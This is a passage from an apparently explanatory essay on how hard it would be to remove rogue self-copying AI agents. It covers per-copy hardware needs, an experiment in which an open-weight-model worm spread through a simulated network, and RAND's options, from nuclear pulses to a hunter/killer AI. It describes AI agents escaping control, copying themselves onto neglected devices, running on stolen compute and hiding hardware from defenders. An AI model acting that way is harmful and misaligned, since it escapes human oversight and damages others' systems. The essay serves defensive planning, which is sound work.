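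The author wrote that the argument would fail if AI companies neglected their own security, or if something prevented them from using their best models for defence. Companies had already neglected their security to some extent. According to the reply, they had carelessly set up much of the hardware they used for training in early 2026, and this had led to the Hugging Face attack. Owners of very valuable computers don't always watch them closely, although they can usually reset them quickly once they find a problem.

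Several people objected that the reply was about the wrong machines. Small open-weight models can run on any computer with a decent graphics card, and even smaller ones can run on a phone. The owners of these machines often neglect them badly. *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* adds that the agents would run on stolen computing power, while defenders have to pay for theirs. An agent that is good only at breaking in, copying itself and avoiding detection can still do enormous damage.

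Defenders could use the same advanced models to make well-maintained machines much harder to attack. If one strong model repeatedly attacks a company's network and another fixes every flaw the first one finds, a worm that runs on a weaker model should find nothing left to exploit. This wouldn't protect a router whose manufacturer no longer issues updates, because a better model can write a patch but can't make anyone install it.

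A participant who works in cybersecurity doubted that most companies would use AI to protect themselves before they were attacked. Free, simple tools can already find the worst weaknesses in a company's network, but IT departments rarely run them. The participant estimated that at least two out of three companies would fall within a few weeks to a targeted attack by someone of medium skill. This is one person's impression, though the participant tried to allow for the fact that companies who call for help have often just been hacked. The participant worried less about newly discovered flaws than about companies that still run Windows XP.

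Project Glasswing, an attempt to make software more secure using advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos, may help. But it seems to concentrate on finding new flaws, which does not remove the old machines still in use.

Another participant suggested that criminals could hide graphics processors and sell computing time to rogue agents for cryptocurrency. Defenders would then have to find the criminals or cut off their electricity or internet access. This arrangement would be an obstacle for defenders, but it would also give police somebody to arrest. Agents that depended on such people would resemble an ordinary botnet more than agents running entirely on stolen devices would.

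### How much hardware a copy needs

Botnets are hard to clean up because they run on cheap, neglected and widely scattered devices. Botnets are a good guide to how hard rogue AI agents would be to clean up only if the agents can run on similar devices.

| Type of agent | What one working copy needs | Who could most easily stop it | Similarity to a botnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading company's largest model | Many data-centre chips | Owners of data centres and servers | Low |
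| An open-weight model on one powerful chip | One high-end graphics processor, or access to one | Companies and people who own such processors | Medium |
| A small model on household devices | One or more cheap devices | Device owners and internet providers | High |
| Text files that use a company's hosted model | A computer and access to the model | The company that hosts the model | Low |

Wijk roughly estimated that one copy of a hypothetical model with about 10 trillion parameters would run on 20 servers with eight high-end chips each, or 160 chips. At Segerie's illustrative price of $1 per chip per hour, this would cost $160 an hour, or about $1.4 million a year. A thousand copies would need 160,000 chips and $1.4 billion a year, and an organisation that size would struggle to stay hidden. A copy that fits on one chip would cost under $9,000 a year at the same price, and a copy on a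 hijacked TV box would have no running costs of its own.

One copy of a large model can run many agents at once, though. Wijk estimated that his 20 servers could produce perhaps 15,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. If each agent used 50 tokens per second, that would be enough for 300 agents. Defenders therefore shouldn't measure a population only by the number of agents. Disconnecting the 20 servers would stop all 300 agents, and disconnecting just one might be enough, unless another machine could take over its part of the model.

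For the largest models, this makes removal look more like taking down command servers than cleaning up infected cameras. Defenders who found a rogue AI's servers could probably shut them down about as quickly as Microsoft shut down TrickBot's, except in havens. Wijk would reply that finding them is the hard part. He thought the agents could set up hardware in ordinary office buildings, where one installation's electricity use would not stand out.

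At the other end of the range, everything that slows botnet cleanup would also slow the removal of agents from household devices. Compulsory quarantine would still help, but it would have to reach millions of households, and no single company could reach them all.

Small models are improving, so the table will not stay accurate for long. One participant in the 2026 debate expected that a home computer would eventually run a model about as capable as a human worker, but that the leading companies' models would be superintelligent by then. If so, defenders would keep their lead, but an agent doesn't need to be smarter than the best defender to log in to a camera with its factory password. As small models improve, more of the neglected machines become useful to such an agent.

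How fast defenders can remove an agent therefore depends heavily on its design. In the earlier model, the maximum removal rate might be far above the copying rate for an AI that needs 160 data-centre chips, but below it for one that needs a few TV boxes, so a determined effort might work against the first but not the second.

### Experiments with self-copying agents

The experiment by Guan and colleagues falls between these extremes. They built a worm powered by an open-weight model from 2025 that was small enough to run on one powerful graphics processor. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, office computers and household-type devices. On average, it copied itself to 20.4 of the 33 machines and took about five days to reach half of the network.

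The worm also worked out a different attack for each target, and it succeeded against some flaws that became public only after its model had been trained. Defenders have usually been able to stop a traditional worm by patching the few flaws it was built to exploit, but patching a single flaw would have protected some machines without stopping this one.

This is good evidence that an AI agent can spread through a badly protected network without human help, but nobody tried to remove this one, so it is poor evidence about whether an agent could survive a determined effort to remove it. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave every machine at least one weakness and let it contact all the others. The network had no antivirus software or active firewall. They describe the layout as a worst case and say their results don't show whether the worm could find rare targets in a well-protected network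 or persist while defenders were watching.

The worm's slow spread should encourage defenders a little. The number of infected machines at first grew by a roughly constant amount per day, instead of doubling at regular intervals, and then grew more slowly as the easy targets ran out. The worm reached half the network in five days, or about three new machines a day. A security team that could find and clean four a day might well have contained it. Guan and colleagues also say that the worm's slow pace gives defenders more time than older worms did, though they expect this advantage to shrink as models get faster.

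Removing copies might also have made the worm less successful at breaking in. Only 44 percent of its individual attempts to exploit a machine worked, and the worm made up for this by having other copies try again. With fewer copies, a difficult machine would have faced fewer attempts. We can't tell from the experiment how large this effect would be, because the copies were free to keep trying for the whole week.

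Most of the infected machines could not run the model themselves, since only five of the 33 represented machines with suitable graphics processors. The worm was designed so that copies on weaker machines would send their questions to a model running elsewhere. In the main experiment, though, all copies of the worm used a shared set of processors that the researchers provided. In a separate test, the worm installed and started its model on a captured machine with its own graphics processor in 22 of 32 attempts.

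Defenders could exploit this dependence. In a company with a similar network, they could begin by disconnecting the five machines with powerful processors. The worm's software would remain on the other infected machines, but it couldn't plan another attack unless it reached a working model somewhere else. A botnet's devices depend on its command servers in much the same way. Unlike a botnet, however, the worm can turn any suitable machine it captures into a new host for the model, so defenders would have to find every host and would still have to clean the other infected machines.

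The researchers did not try to hide the worm, and its activity had recognisable patterns that security software could look for. Guan and colleagues warn that an attacker could build a version that is much harder to detect.

Earlier tests of self-replication provide even less evidence about removal. Guan and colleagues note that these tests measured whether an agent could obtain computing power, copy itself and start the copy, but not whether it could spread by breaking into a varied network. Critics of one such test pointed out online that the agent had ready-made scripts for copying itself and that anyone who caught it could easily have shut it down. Zhou and Freeman's experiment with eight cloud machines also had no defender.

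A more informative experiment would include both a worm and a security team trying to remove it. Researchers could release the worm into a closed network where most machines were well protected, wait a few days, and then let the team start removing it with a fixed budget. Repeating this with several budgets could show whether the last few copies disappeared or whether extra effort stopped helping. Researchers could also make a few machines off limits to the team, to represent havens and devices that nobody cleans. None of the experiments discussed here did anything like this, so claims about removing AI agents still depend mostly on comparisons and arguments.

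### Nuclear pulses

Governments could in principle go far beyond police work and quarantine. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He considered them only for an extreme case in which a rogue AI had spread around the world, or was about to, and posed an imminent and catastrophic threat to humanity and the US government. These measures are close to the most a government could do if it made stopping a rogue AI a priority.

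The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and electronic parts on the ground. At full strength, a pulse could put 500 volts into a metal antenna one centimetre long, enough to destroy some small components. The aim would be to wreck the computers the AI runs on, or at least their power supply.

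The pulse from a single explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field would be above three-quarters of its maximum strength over only about 100,000. To cover a tenth of the Earth's land at that strength, a government would need about 150 explosions, a figure that Vermeer calls an extreme notional example. Covering the contiguous United States alone would take roughly 50 to 100. The explosions could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere takes time to recover between them.

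Even then, nobody knows how many computers would stop working. A windowless building with metal walls would reduce the field inside to about a tenth, and concrete or brick would also weaken it. Large data centres may therefore be among the better-protected targets. Power lines and devices attached to long cables are more vulnerable. Vermeer thinks setting off such a pulse may be the only way to find out its real effect.

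The plan would also have to hurt the AI more than it hurt the people fighting it. People would lose much of their electricity, communications and computing, while the AI might recover from backups or shielded machines. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like the start of a nuclear attack and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the plan may not be viable, which seems to understate these problems.

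Destroying the hardware would be an absurd way to remove agents from household devices. These devices are wherever people live, so defenders would have to destroy the electronics of most of the world's population to reach them. No government would do this to remove agents that were merely a nuisance. A government that tried would probably not remove them all, because some devices would survive in basements and concrete flats, and others would be sitting unplugged in warehouses.

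### Shutting down the internet

Vermeer's second measure is to shut down the internet to stop the AI from spreading further or coordinating its copies. He considers interfering with the system that routes traffic between large networks, disabling the directory that translates domain names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting cables and exchange points.

Interfering with routing would require control of nearly all of the companies that run the internet's main networks, most of which are probably outside the United States. The directory that translates domain names into numerical addresses is an easier target, because twelve organisations run its most important servers and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, with the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many other computers keep copies of the directory, so it would take about a day for most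 lookups to fail. An AI could also store the numerical addresses it needed instead of looking them up.

Physical disconnection would be more thorough, but the world has more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, plus satellites and private connections. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but Vermeer thinks completely disconnecting the internet in time to stop a rogue AI would be physically impossible.

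Even a partial shutdown would do enormous harm. Banks, emergency services, factories and power companies depend on the internet, and a longer shutdown would harm more people. Segerie had made the same objection in 2024, saying that stopping the internet would in practice mean starving the cities over time.

A perfect shutdown would also only contain the AI. In the earlier model, it would reduce the copying rate to roughly zero without removing existing copies, so the population would shrink only as fast as defenders cleaned the machines. Starting from 100,000 copies, it would take around 64 days to get down to the last one if owners removed them at the rate for Mirai infections under quarantine, about 18 percent a day. At the rate for Conficker, 0.13 percent a day, it would take 24 years.

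Even 64 days is optimistic, because defenders would have to coordinate the cleanup without the network they normally use for it. Quarantine works because a provider can show customers a web page that explains the problem, and software companies deliver patches over the internet. Machines in the same home or office could also keep infecting each other over the local network, which works without an outside connection.

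The shutdown would work best against agents that need a connection to run. An agent made of text files would stop if it couldn't reach its hosted model, and a large model spread across distant servers would stop if the links between them failed. But the company hosting the first agent's model could stop that agent much more easily, and the distributed model would resume when the connection came back. Agents that carried a complete small model on a single machine would keep running throughout.

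A short, planned disconnection of one company or region is much more realistic. It worked for Healey's investment bank during the SQL Slammer outbreak because the bank controlled its own machines and could decide what to fix. A national government doesn't have that control over its citizens' TV boxes.

### Software that fights the AI

The third measure is to release other software against the AI. Vermeer describes two versions. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the machines the AI was using and waste the computing power it needed. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI and delete it.

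Digital vermin would have to spread to new kinds of machines and change quickly enough to keep the AI from deleting them, but they would not have to be very intelligent. They would also slow down everything else on an infected machine. On household devices this might help, since an owner whose TV box stopped working properly might unplug it, but in a hospital it could be disastrous. Designers would want a way to switch the vermin off afterwards, but Vermeer notes that the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it first.

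A hunter/killer AI would do less damage if it worked as intended. It would need to break into machines, beat an opponent that adapts, and remain under human control. Vermeer suspects that the last two may conflict, because an AI that has to wait for permission or obey strict limits could lose to one that doesn't. Loosening the limits might create a second rogue AI.

Its main advantage would be computing power. A government could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to gather small amounts of computing power from many devices. This applies the 2026 debate's argument about better-equipped defenders to removal instead of protection. Vermeer considers this kind of software more likely to work than the pulse or the shutdown, but he calls it highly speculative.

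Guan and colleagues suggest a more modest version, which would adapt their own worm to find and fix weaknesses in an organisation's network. Defenders could run it with the owner's permission, and it would not have to spread beyond that network. But it would not help owners who never asked for it, and they have most of the neglected machines. To reach those machines, a government would have to let the program enter private devices without consent, in many countries at once. The judges who let the FBI delete malware were approving commands that investigators had already tested, and a judge would find it much harder to approve software that decides for itself how to get in.

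A hunter/killer AI might also leave some devices infected, as the simulated white worm did in some kinds of network. A more intelligent hunter could leave fewer, but it still couldn't reach a copy on a machine that was switched off during the search.

### Local measures and the authority to use them

Vermeer's pessimism applies only to measures that could work worldwide and that one country could take quickly by itself. He excludes local measures, such as cutting power to data centres or dividing networks into separate parts, and all non-technical responses. He also excludes missile or microwave attacks on infrastructure because they would be difficult to carry out globally. His paper is therefore not evidence that local measures would fail. He says that if defenders could identify particular targets, cutting power to a group of data centres would probably be better than a nuclear pulse.

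Cutting the power could work very well against an AI that needs a data centre. The building has a known address, somebody can order the electricity company to disconnect it, and the damage is limited to the building's customers. Engineers could then reset the machines before reconnecting them. Several countries could do this on the same day if they had agreed to beforehand. Vermeer recommends this kind of planning because a coordinated response could replace much riskier actions that one country might take alone.

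A power cut is far less useful against household devices. Suppose a government switched off a city's electricity for an hour to remove AI agents from its TV boxes. Agents that can survive a restart would return as soon as the power did. The others would disappear from the city, but copies elsewhere could reinfect the boxes within hours because the boxes would still have the same weaknesses. Defenders would do better to use the hour to block the boxes' connections, which internet providers can do without cutting the power.

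Even where local measures would work, somebody needs the authority to use them. The forum post *How do you shut down an escaped model?* raises this question for Ngo's side of the debate. If you knew that an escaped model was running on Amazon's cloud service and called the company, would the staff believe you, and would they have the legal right to shut it down?

If the agent had stolen its computing power or paid for it with a stolen card, responding should be fairly easy. Cloud companies already close criminals' accounts, although their staff have no similar experience with rogue AI.

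An agent that earned its money honestly and paid its bills might not be breaking any law. One participant in the 2024 debate knew of no law in any country that forbids an autonomous AI from existing, provided that it obeys other laws. A company could probably still refuse to serve it, but a competitor might accept it as a customer. Governments could address this with fairly little effort before any such agent exists by deciding who may order a shutdown, what evidence is required, and who compensates the company's other customers if the order is a mistake.
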